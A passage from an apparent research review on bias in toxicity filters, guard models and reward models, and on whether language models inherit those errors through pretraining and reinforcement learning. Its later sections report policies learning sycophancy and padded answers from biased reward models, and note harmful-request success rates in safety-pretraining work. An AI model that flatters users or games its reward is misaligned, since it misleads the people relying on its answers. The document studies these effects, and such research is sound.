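| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The sexual-word list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people. The slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often, so the paper's statement that this happens "across systems" is too broad.

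The rates are hard to interpret. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The four filters' rates should then add up to at least 100% in every row, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. If the sentences were preselected this way, the rates also don't measure how often a typical mention of a group gets flagged.

Sexual vocabulary probably explains most of the result for Central America. Almost all of these sentences (99.3%) contained a word from the sexual-word list. The guard models may have been reacting to sexual text that happened to mention the region, perhaps a batch of similar advertisements. Ranking the study's ten regions by how often the sexual-word list flagged them gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often Qwen3Guard did, which also fits this explanation. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which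 would put different region names into otherwise identical sentences.

The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to the result for transgender people, since more of those sentences also contained a listed sexual word. The flags may still be wrong, because earlier research cited in the paper found that such lists also remove sex education and ordinary writing by queer people.

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge scored 0.60 with each other. Each scored 0.50 with the list of sexual words, but they scored only 0.30 and 0.34 with Llama Guard. Replacing one guard model with another would therefore change which text a developer removes about as much as replacing it with a word list, at least on sentences like these.

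Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove, agreeing on 85% of them. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. One sentence flagged by the Dolma classifier described scraping a wart to look for blood clots. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so these percentages are not error rates for a whole corpus. The students also weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, rather than judging whether it was toxic.

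### Is it the dialect, or just unfamiliar text?

A classifier may do badly on a dialect simply because the text is unlike its training data. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested this explanation on safety filters that check prompts for text-to-image systems for harmful content. The researchers had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into each of five other varieties of English. They also made copies of the original prompts and added random typing errors until each copy was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a space. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, the typing errors should have caused about as many false alarms as the dialects.

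A filter's bias against one dialect doesn't predict how it treats another. A filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans. Typing errors that altered the prompts by the same amount changed the rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. With the effect of typing errors subtracted, dialect raised the rate by 28 points for Chicano English and 17 for African American English. It had no effect for Indian English and lowered the rate by 7 points for Jamaican English.

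Kim and colleagues also trained their own versions of this filter. When all the training examples were in standard English, the false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average, though this varied a lot between training runs. When 1% of the examples were in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. Leaving dialect out of the training data can therefore bias a filter, even if no dialect has been labelled as toxic. This is good evidence for the sampling explanation, and it suggests that adding a small share of dialect examples might remove the bias.

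The dialect prompts are the study's weak point. A language model wrote them, no native speakers checked them, and they may exaggerate each dialect. The retrained filters were also tested on prompts written in the same artificial way as their training examples, so 1% might not be enough for dialect as people write it.

LatentGuard, another filter in the study, flagged 52% of the harmful prompts in AAE but only 37% of the same prompts in standard English. All of these prompts were harmful, so the flags were correct, and the filter protected less well against the standard English versions. The paper nevertheless counts the difference as over-flagging.

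### Blind spots

OpenAI's Moderation API, which the company uses to screen its own training data, made the opposite mistake in this study. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Typing errors accounted for part of these drops, leaving a dialect effect of about two points in each case. Its detection rate also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, although Kim and colleagues ran no typing-error comparison for German. The differences between dialects are small compared with the roughly 70% of harmful prompts it missed in standard English.

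The gaps between languages can be much larger. Hartmann and colleagues cite an example from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who removes everything above 0.5 would keep the Hindi insult and remove the English one. Perspective supports Hindi, but researchers may need a different threshold for it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used Perspective on about 20 million Hindi posts and counted everything above 0.2 as toxic.

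*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite problem in German, which Perspective scores as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold would then remove too much German and too little Hindi. Removing a fixed percentage of each language's documents, as the *Apertus* developers did, avoids this problem. But it doesn't help if the classifier fails to recognise the abusive words, because the wrong documents will then rank highest.

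Hateful text that avoids abusive words can also get past a classifier. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 systems on several collections of hateful and harmless text. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful texts and most of its flags are correct. They averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, Perspective scored 0.75 and the Moderation API 0.51. On a collection of implicit hate, which relies on hints and stereotypes, they scored 0.60 and 0.40.

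A score of 0.40 is very low. In another test, the Moderation API gave every sentence the same verdict, and so did a small language model that scored 0.39 on implicit hate. Perspective's score is harder to judge because Jigsaw built it to detect rudeness and the test measured hate detection, so some of Perspective's misses may be correct by its own definition.

Classifiers also miss some harm because of how they are designed. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Abuse further down a web page would not affect the score unless the developer had first split the page into short pieces. Most toxicity filters also do not cover some kinds of harm that guard models do. Stranisci and colleagues ran guard models on sentences that all four filters in their study had passed. More than two thirds of Llama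 Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property. MD-Judge marked 2,948 of the sentences as toxic or demeaning, the kind of harm the filters are supposed to catch, but nobody checked how many of those labels were correct.

### How classifiers age

A classifier's labels reflect the language and attitudes of the time when people wrote them, and both change. Communities have reclaimed some slurs, such as "queer", and use them without hostility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often. Harmless words can also become insults. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult.

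Such words are hard to classify because they usually keep their old meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "snowflake", which still also means a piece of snow. A word list can leave it out and miss the insult, or include it and flag weather reports. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) likewise warns that outdated lists cause both misses and false alarms. A classifier that uses context can do better if its training data contains the new meaning, but such insults are often deliberately ambiguous.

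Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10–15% of their F1 score on text from well after their training period. *Hatevolution*, a newer paper, at first appears to show a similar decline. There, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 systems on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most were worse at finding hate in the later posts. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

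But GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after all of these posts were written. A better explanation is that hateful posts became rarer in the collection. One small model in the study flagged no posts as hateful in any year, and its scores for harmless posts imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false alarms, so its F1 score drops even if its error rates stay the same. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, this change alone would have lowered its score to about 0.63. Changes in language could therefore explain only a small part of the decline.

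Perspective's F1 score for hateful posts moved between 0.35 and 0.51 with no clear trend. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime, so these scores don't show that a fixed copy would age well. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined synonym. Perspective's classification changed for 2.9% of the sentences and GPT-4o's for 9.4%. Many of the new words were ordinary ones such as "doomscrolling", so the result may not apply to new slurs.

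### Did Perspective's standards change?

The clearest record of a classifier changing over time comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators scored the sentences with Perspective in 2020 or earlier, chose 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when the same text was scored again in February 2023, although the counts in its table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. About 5,200 full sentences were still in the most toxic quarter of the scale, down from 25,000.

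They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many of the models had nearly equal scores, so small changes reordered them. The old ranking had compared models scored with different versions of Perspective as if the versions were the same.

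Scores apparently fell between 2020 and 2023 because retraining corrected the old version's mistakes, rather than because society, or at least Jigsaw, had become more tolerant. Among the prompts whose scores fell furthest, "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Neither sentence was offensive in 2020, but the old version seems to have reacted to foreign names and unfamiliar technical terms. The largest increases were for prompts with creative obscenities that the old version had missed.

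Jigsaw may also have changed the scale. The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and if all scores drop, fewer exceed 0.5 even if the classifier still ranks the texts in the same order. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless, and rescaling could account for many of them. It can't explain the 232 that went from harmless to toxic, because it would have moved prompts across the threshold in only one direction. To find out how much rescaling matters, researchers could choose a new threshold that flags as many prompts as the old one did, then see which prompts still change label. Measuring a change in social norms would require new ratings from people to compare with ratings from 2020.

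Whatever the reason for the change, a corpus filtered with the 2020 scores would still be missing the sentence about the Indonesian football club.

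## Do models pretrained on filtered or tagged text inherit the errors?

Even if a filter removes too much of one group's text, the finished model may still handle that group's language well. Testing this requires training one model on the filtered text and a control model on the unfiltered text, then comparing them. Few researchers have done this because pretraining is expensive.

### Models trained on text filtered by Perspective

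In the most direct experiment, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). One was trained on all of C4. The other three were trained only on documents that Perspective scored no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. All four had the same design and number of training steps, so the model trained on all of C4 serves as the control.

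These thresholds are very strict. For moderating comments, Welbl and colleagues advise thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, partly because its creators had already applied their blocklist. Even the loosest filter removed 15% of the corpus, so about 96% of the documents it removed scored below 0.5. Researchers usually measure error rates at a threshold of 0.5, so we can learn little from those rates about what these filters removed.

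The filters did reduce toxicity. The researchers had each model write 25 short continuations of every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5. They also had the models write without a prompt.

| Training text | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
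| Scores up to 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But when Perspective scored a continuation above 0.75, raters were much less likely to call it toxic if it came from a filtered model than if it came from the control model. After the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false positives.

Many of the false alarms involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the control model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

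The filtered model produced far fewer high-scoring continuations overall, and a larger share of those were flagged by Perspective because they contained the word "gay". These percentages therefore don't show that the model wrote about gay people more often. If anything, they suggest it only partly inherited the classifier's errors. It had learned only from documents scoring 0.05 or less, yet it still wrote sentences with "gay" that Perspective scored above 0.5, although some of the prompts may have introduced the subject.

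### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues also measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. They included a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, that was trained on all of C4 and is useful for comparison.

| Model | All of C4 | Least toxic text (below 0.1) | Most toxic text (0.5 and above) |
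|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, all of C4 | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion, scores up to 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million, all of C4 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.91 |

On C4 as a whole, the strictest filter hurt performance about as much as shrinking the model to less than a third of its size, but the filter's effect was much larger on the most toxic text. The small model was worse than the control by 0.25 on the least toxic text and 0.29 on the most toxic. The filtered model was worse by 0.17 on the least toxic text and 0.90 on the most toxic, which is the kind of text that Perspective removed.

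That is what the developers of a toxicity filter want, as long as the removed text really is toxic. To see whether filtering also harmed predictions about particular groups, the researchers measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The control model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors than for male actors, and more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. The largest increase was for Hispanic Americans, the group whose sentences the control model had predicted best, so the filter did more than widen existing gaps. The paper plots these increases but doesn't tabulate them, so their size is hard to compare with the losses above.

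The results for dialect were similar, with filtering raising the loss more on tweets in AAE than on tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The control model's loss was 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the others. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. Removing the tweets that scored above 0.5 would lower the odds of AAE against the other variety by about 15%, close to the 17% in the invented corpus earlier. The filters in the experiment were much stricter than a 0.5 cutoff.

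### Is this inheritance or a side effect of correct filtering?

Welbl and colleagues describe these results as a transfer of the classifier's bias to the language model. That probably explains part of the results, since Perspective often over-flags AAE and identity terms. But a toxicity filter that made no mistakes could produce some of the same gaps. Much online abuse targets women and minorities, so removing only abusive documents would still remove more text about these groups than about others. Some of the AAE tweets presumably also contain real insults, and a model that has seen fewer insults will predict those tweets less well.

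The Wikipedia sentences are better evidence than the tweets because they are almost certainly harmless. This rules out toxicity in the test text as an explanation, though not toxicity in the training documents that the filter removed. To settle the question, the experiment would have needed a third kind of model, trained on the output of a less biased filter that removes the same number of documents. If that model's losses for women and for AAE were lower, the difference would come from Perspective's errors.

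The filtered model also had an advantage for people who write in AAE. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, human raters gave the control model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for AAE prompts and 0.10 for the others. For the most strictly filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 continuations per group and standard errors of up to 0.04, the differences between dialects are too small to be meaningful, but the drop for AAE prompts is large. Perspective's scores did show a gap between dialects. By its scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 72% for AAE prompts and 59% for the others before filtering, and 22% and 14% after it. Since the human ratings showed no clear gap, at least some of the gap in Perspective's scores is probably due to its bias.

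### Why a small loss gap can hide a large bias

Loss is a convenient measure, but it can miss a severe bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a model whose outputs pass through a filter. Suppose the model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $p(x)$, and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$, which is never less than some small number $\varepsilon$. Whenever the filter rejects a text, the model tries again. The probability of ending up with $x$ is then

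$$\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,p(x),$$

where $Z$, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ shows that the loss per token can rise by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$.

Suppose the filter accepts harmless AAE only 1% of the time and always accepts everything else. The system would then produce AAE about a hundredth as often, relative to other text, as the unfiltered model. But the loss on a 100-token AAE passage would rise by at most $4.6/100$, or about 0.05, because the penalty for an unlikely dialect applies once per passage and is averaged over all its tokens. The loosest training filter raised the loss on C4 as a whole by about the same amount, and few people would notice an increase that small.

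The proof covers filtered outputs, but Welbl and colleagues argue that filtered training data has the same problem. If a model matches its corpus perfectly, training a new model on the outputs that pass the filter is the same as training it on the filtered corpus. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

### Further training on harmless comments

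The other early experiment started with a model that was already trained. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Only one of the four changes the model itself, by training it further on comments from the Civil Comments dataset that human annotators had labelled non-toxic.

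Their test of dialect is better controlled than DeepMind's because it pairs tweets in AAE with standard English equivalents. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Further training raised perplexity on the non-toxic standard English tweets, but raised it more on the AAE equivalents and on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Longer training widened the gap.

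People labeled the comments in this experiment directly, without a classifier. The result suggests that a language model can pick up the bias in the human labels that developers use to train classifiers such as Detoxify. A classifier trained on the same comments could pass on that bias and add its own errors.

The experiment lacks an important control, a GPT-2 trained further on all the comments, toxic or not. Comments on news sites probably contain little AAE, so training on any large set of them might make a model worse at AAE, whatever the labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise in perplexity comes from training on comments and testing on tweets, but they don't measure how much of the dialect gap this explains. The test could also understate the gap, because they used Perspective to pick out the non-toxic tweets and so probably left out harmless AAE tweets that Perspective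 wrongly flags.

Crowdworkers also compared the four models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. They rated every model except the further-trained one less fluent than the original. With AAE prompts, though, all four models' continuations strayed from the topic more than the original's did.

The paper's most extreme results come from two methods that steer the model while it writes, without changing its weights. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity at each step. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic standard English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on the toxicity data. With GeDi at its strongest setting, perplexity on AAE was almost 400 times that on standard English, compared with about three times for the original GPT-2.

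Neither result shows inheritance, because the model returns to normal when the developer turns the steering off. But both show how far the same labels can steer a model away from AAE and identity terms when the steering is strong enough.

### Tagging instead of removing

Korbak and colleagues cite both of these papers as reasons to keep flagged text in the training data and tag it. They trained 124-million-parameter models on the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, code and other text. Tagging cut toxicity to about a thirteenth, by Detoxify's own scores, with very little loss of ability. After training on a standard set of language tasks, the tagged model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 71.0 for a model trained on filtered text.

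Keeping the text should help the model understand AAE but may not help it write AAE. Prompting with the "good" tag gives the same mix of dialects as removing everything tagged "bad", according to the formula for tagged text. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments, including those in the appendices, measure toxicity, resistance to hostile prompts, performance on language tasks and variety of output, but not dialect or identity terms.

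The measure of word variety comes closest to showing whether the models inherited the classifier's errors. The tagged model, and to a lesser degree the filtered one, used a narrower range of words than the ordinary model. This could be because they lost some minority varieties of English, or only because they stopped swearing.

The threshold is more concerning. Korbak and colleagues tried several and settled on a Detoxify score of 0.00056, so a sentence could be tagged "bad" even if Detoxify gave it a 99.9% chance of being harmless. With a threshold this low, a large share of ordinary AAE sentences could be tagged "bad" if Detoxify scores harmless AAE slightly higher than other harmless text. This could happen even if Detoxify rarely scores AAE above the usual threshold of 0.5, in which case an audit at that threshold would find little wrong.

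### Does it matter when the labels come in?

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether adding the tags later would give the same benefit. They continued training ordinary models on tagged text, for 1.66 billion tokens after 50% of pretraining or for roughly 300 million tokens after 90%. Neither matched the model trained with tags throughout, and the shorter period of tagged training gave worse results.

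In the paper's parallel experiment, a detector tagged sentences containing personal information such as email addresses. The model trained on tagged text from the start produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 and 0.0023 for the other two models. The gap was wider under attack. An automated adversary needed ten rounds of prompt-writing to extract as much personal information from the model trained on tagged text from the start as it extracted from a fine-tuned model in one round.

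Both late additions were also long compared with typical fine-tuning. The shorter one used about 10% of the training budget, while the fine-tuning runs that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

Labels therefore seem to shape a model more when they are present from the start of training. The experiment measured the labels' intended effect, not the effect of their mistakes, but training treats correct and incorrect labels alike. A biased classifier may well do more lasting harm in pretraining than in a short period of fine-tuning, although reinforcement learning, which these results don't cover, can have a much stronger effect.

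Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Safety Pretraining* for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a different labeller, which scored web text for safety from 0 to 5. They inserted a warning marker at random positions in the unsafe text. When the model generated text, the software discarded the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The researchers then trained the model further on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time if the researchers had used the marker in pretraining, and about 30% if they first introduced it during instruction training.

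This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The model with the early marker seems to have also learned from rewritten versions of harmful pages, sample refusals and moral lessons, while the other model had ordinary pretraining. That extra material lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% even without a marker. Still, Korbak's main finding has now held up in a model about 14 times as large, with a different labeller and a different measure of harm.

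Maini and colleagues also found that filtering alone could make a model less safe. A model trained only on text that the labeller rated completely safe complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on everything. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which would be a problem even if every label were right.

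The researchers' closest test of inherited over-flagging used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The safety-trained model refused no more of them than the ordinary model, although they mention over-refusal as a modest drawback elsewhere in the paper. The test covers only subject matter, so a model could pass it and still be worse at African American English.

### Toxicity filters or quality filters?

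Some later evidence suggests that quality filters may do more damage than toxicity filters. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang. They measured how well a billion-parameter model pretrained on Dolma, an open corpus, predicted these sentences. Then they compared the results for each slang term with the scores Dolma's own filters gave the same sentences.

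How well the model predicted a term was significantly correlated with the term's quality score, but not with its toxicity score. The researchers measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the correlation with quality was negative, so the model was better at predicting slang that the filter rated highly. They explain this by saying that filtering out low-quality examples leads to *lower* bits per byte, which would mean better prediction. Presumably they meant higher, since they then suggest that quality filters cause the poor representation of queer slang.

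The toxicity result is consistent with DeepMind's, because a mild filter can leave a dialect nearly intact even when a stricter one based on a similar classifier would not. At a threshold of 0.5, Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged only 7.8% of the slang sentences, so it would have removed few sentences like them. DeepMind's strictest filter removed 78% of a whole corpus.

The result for quality is suggestive at best because it lacks a control model trained on unfiltered text. Sentences in a more conventional style are easier to predict, and a quality filter is likely to score them higher, so the correlation could appear even if the filter had removed nothing. Veloso and colleagues also compared models trained on 25 different data mixtures. Those with a Common Crawl mix generally predicted the slang better than those with a FineWeb mix. This agrees with the low share of AAE in FineWeb-Edu,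 but the mixtures differ in more than their filters.

Filtering less may have a drawback too. Across the 25 mixtures, the models that predicted queer slang better tended to show more bias against queer people on a separate test. The correlation was weak (−0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.07) and may be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that much of the web text containing this slang is hostile or written by outsiders, so a model learns the stereotypes along with the vocabulary.

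An older and larger set of experiments confirms that toxicity filters and quality filters have different effects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Their Perspective filters used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95, much looser than DeepMind's. Removing toxic documents again reduced toxic output and made the models worse at other tasks, while removing low-quality documents made them better at most tasks but more toxic.

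In these corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores, and books in particular scored high on both. A developer who replaces a toxicity filter with a quality filter therefore swaps one set of side effects for another. Longpre and colleagues tested question answering, toxicity and the effects of outdated data, but not dialect.

### Have newer experiments repeated the dialect results?

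Later work supports the general effects of filtering and tagging. Longpre and colleagues replicated the fall in toxic output and the loss of ability, and Maini and colleagues the advantage of early labels. The evidence of unequal harm to AAE comes mainly from the two 2021 papers, and newer experiments that train a model on filtered or tagged text and then measure the effect on dialect are hard to find. The 2026 audit of filters and guard models by Stranisci and colleagues examined the classifiers' decisions but did not train a language model on the results. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes German models of up to a billion parameters trained on strictly filtered text, but leaves tests for toxicity and demographic bias to future work.

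The age of the evidence matters because models have grown. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* is 50 times the size of DeepMind's. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so they may need less surviving AAE to learn the dialect well. They may also gain less from filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on a raw pool of web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. Their loss curves cross during training, and cross earlier for larger models. According to the paper, this suggests that pretraining is surprisingly robust to low-quality text.

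A larger model can't learn from text that the filter removed, and a strict filter may leave very little of a dialect that was already rare. Making the model larger also doesn't change the proportions of the corpus, so a model that predicts its training text perfectly will write African American English (AAE) as rarely as it appears in the filtered text.

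## Do models trained on a fixed reward inherit its errors?

In reinforcement learning, the labeller is usually a reward model. The policy inherits the reward model's errors only if those errors are systematic and training passes them on. Researchers have studied reward models' errors much more than their effects on policies, and almost all the evidence on dialect is about reward models alone.

### Do reward models mark down African American English?

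The main evidence on dialect comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. The paper used translation rules to create a second version of each prompt and answer in African American English.

The 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score 78% of the time on average for the original texts, and about 4 percentage points less often for the AAE versions. All 17 did worse on the AAE versions, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

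Lower accuracy mainly weakens the training signal on prompts in AAE. Mire and colleagues also had the reward models score two versions of the same answer to AAE prompts, one in AAE and one in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (the average difference divided by its spread) from 0.34 to 0.85. Training on these scores would push a policy towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAE.

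The study's weak point is its translations. The rules change spelling as well as grammar, and AAE-speaking students had rated the output of the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. In one translated answer, "upload" became "uploat." A reward model might penalize that as a typing error, and the study has no typing-error comparison like the one Kim and colleagues ran on safety filters.

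Mire and colleagues got a different result when they scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in AAE paired with mainstream English versions. Nine of the 17 reward models scored the AAE texts significantly higher, six scored the mainstream texts higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also flawed, because tweets aren't answers to prompts and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. Even so, the result makes it unclear how much of the bias in the main test comes from dialect and how much from artificial spelling.

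### Errors that cancel in training

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent effects in ten reward models. Each model scored correct answers to reasoning problems twice, once with the problem in standard English and once in AAE. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, answers scored 0.43 higher with the standard English version for algorithm problems and 0.14 higher with the AAE version for planning problems.

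In one family of reward models, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of standard English to 0.19 in favour of African American English after instruction tuning. This dialect gap evidently wasn't a fixed property of the underlying model, although *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes how reward models take some value biases from the language models they are built on.

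Elle didn't train a policy on these scores, and the gaps might have no effect if someone did. An offset (the same change to the score of every answer to a prompt) cancels out in the formula for the best policy. It also cancels out in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only the difference between their scores, so its scores would fit the training data equally well with any offset added.

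Elle's test changes the prompt and keeps the answer the same. With only one answer per problem, we can't tell whether each gap is an offset, a change specific to that answer, or both. Mire and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt, so the preference they found would not cancel out.

Offsets do matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose the developer collects answers to many prompts and fine-tunes a model on those that score above a fixed threshold. A reward model that scores all answers to AAE prompts too low would remove those prompts from the training data, much as a biased filter does in pretraining.

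Elle also ran a test with a fixed prompt, which asked for the greatest thing ever in one word or part of a word. Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is the opposite of Mire and colleagues' main result. However, none of these is a sensible answer to the question, so the scores are a poor guide to how a reward model treats whole answers.

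### Do policies pick up a reward model's bias?

The most direct test is to train the same policy on two versions of a reward model, one with the bias and one without. Liu, Miao and colleagues did this in *BiasReducer* (2026), using two small language models and an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model. Style strongly influenced the reward model's judgments. On a set of answer pairs in which style conflicted with people's preferences, it chose the answer people preferred only 20% of the time.

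The researchers made a corrected copy of the reward model by adjusting its last layer so that its scores depended less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy). The corrected copy chose the preferred answer 56% of the time. They trained each policy with GRPO on either the original reward model or the corrected copy, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results.

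| Policy | Training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Corrected reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Corrected reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

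Qwen's answers became 21% longer after training on the original reward and 4% longer after training on the corrected one. The policy trained on the corrected reward is the control, because training on a good reward can also make answers longer. Both policies trained on the original reward wrote longer and more padded answers than the control, and the answers were no better. Sycophancy was also higher, but this result is less certain because the rates are low and come from a single judge, without margins of error.

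To study sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. They had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N selection. As the number of answers grew, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-N selection, trains the model.

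The researchers in both studies used biases that the reward models already had, but in *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in the labels and followed it through to the finished model. In their task, a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They varied only the person's name and pronouns. Whenever a preference label went against the gender stereotype, they flipped it with a set probability, which they raised in steps.

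For each level of bias, the researchers trained reward models on the labels, used them to pick the best answers from a pool, and fine-tuned a language model on those answers. With ordinary reward models, flipping more labels made the fine-tuned model recommend the stereotypical job more often. It also made the model's film recommendations more stereotypical, although the fine-tuning had covered only jobs. The pattern was similar for all three language models tested.

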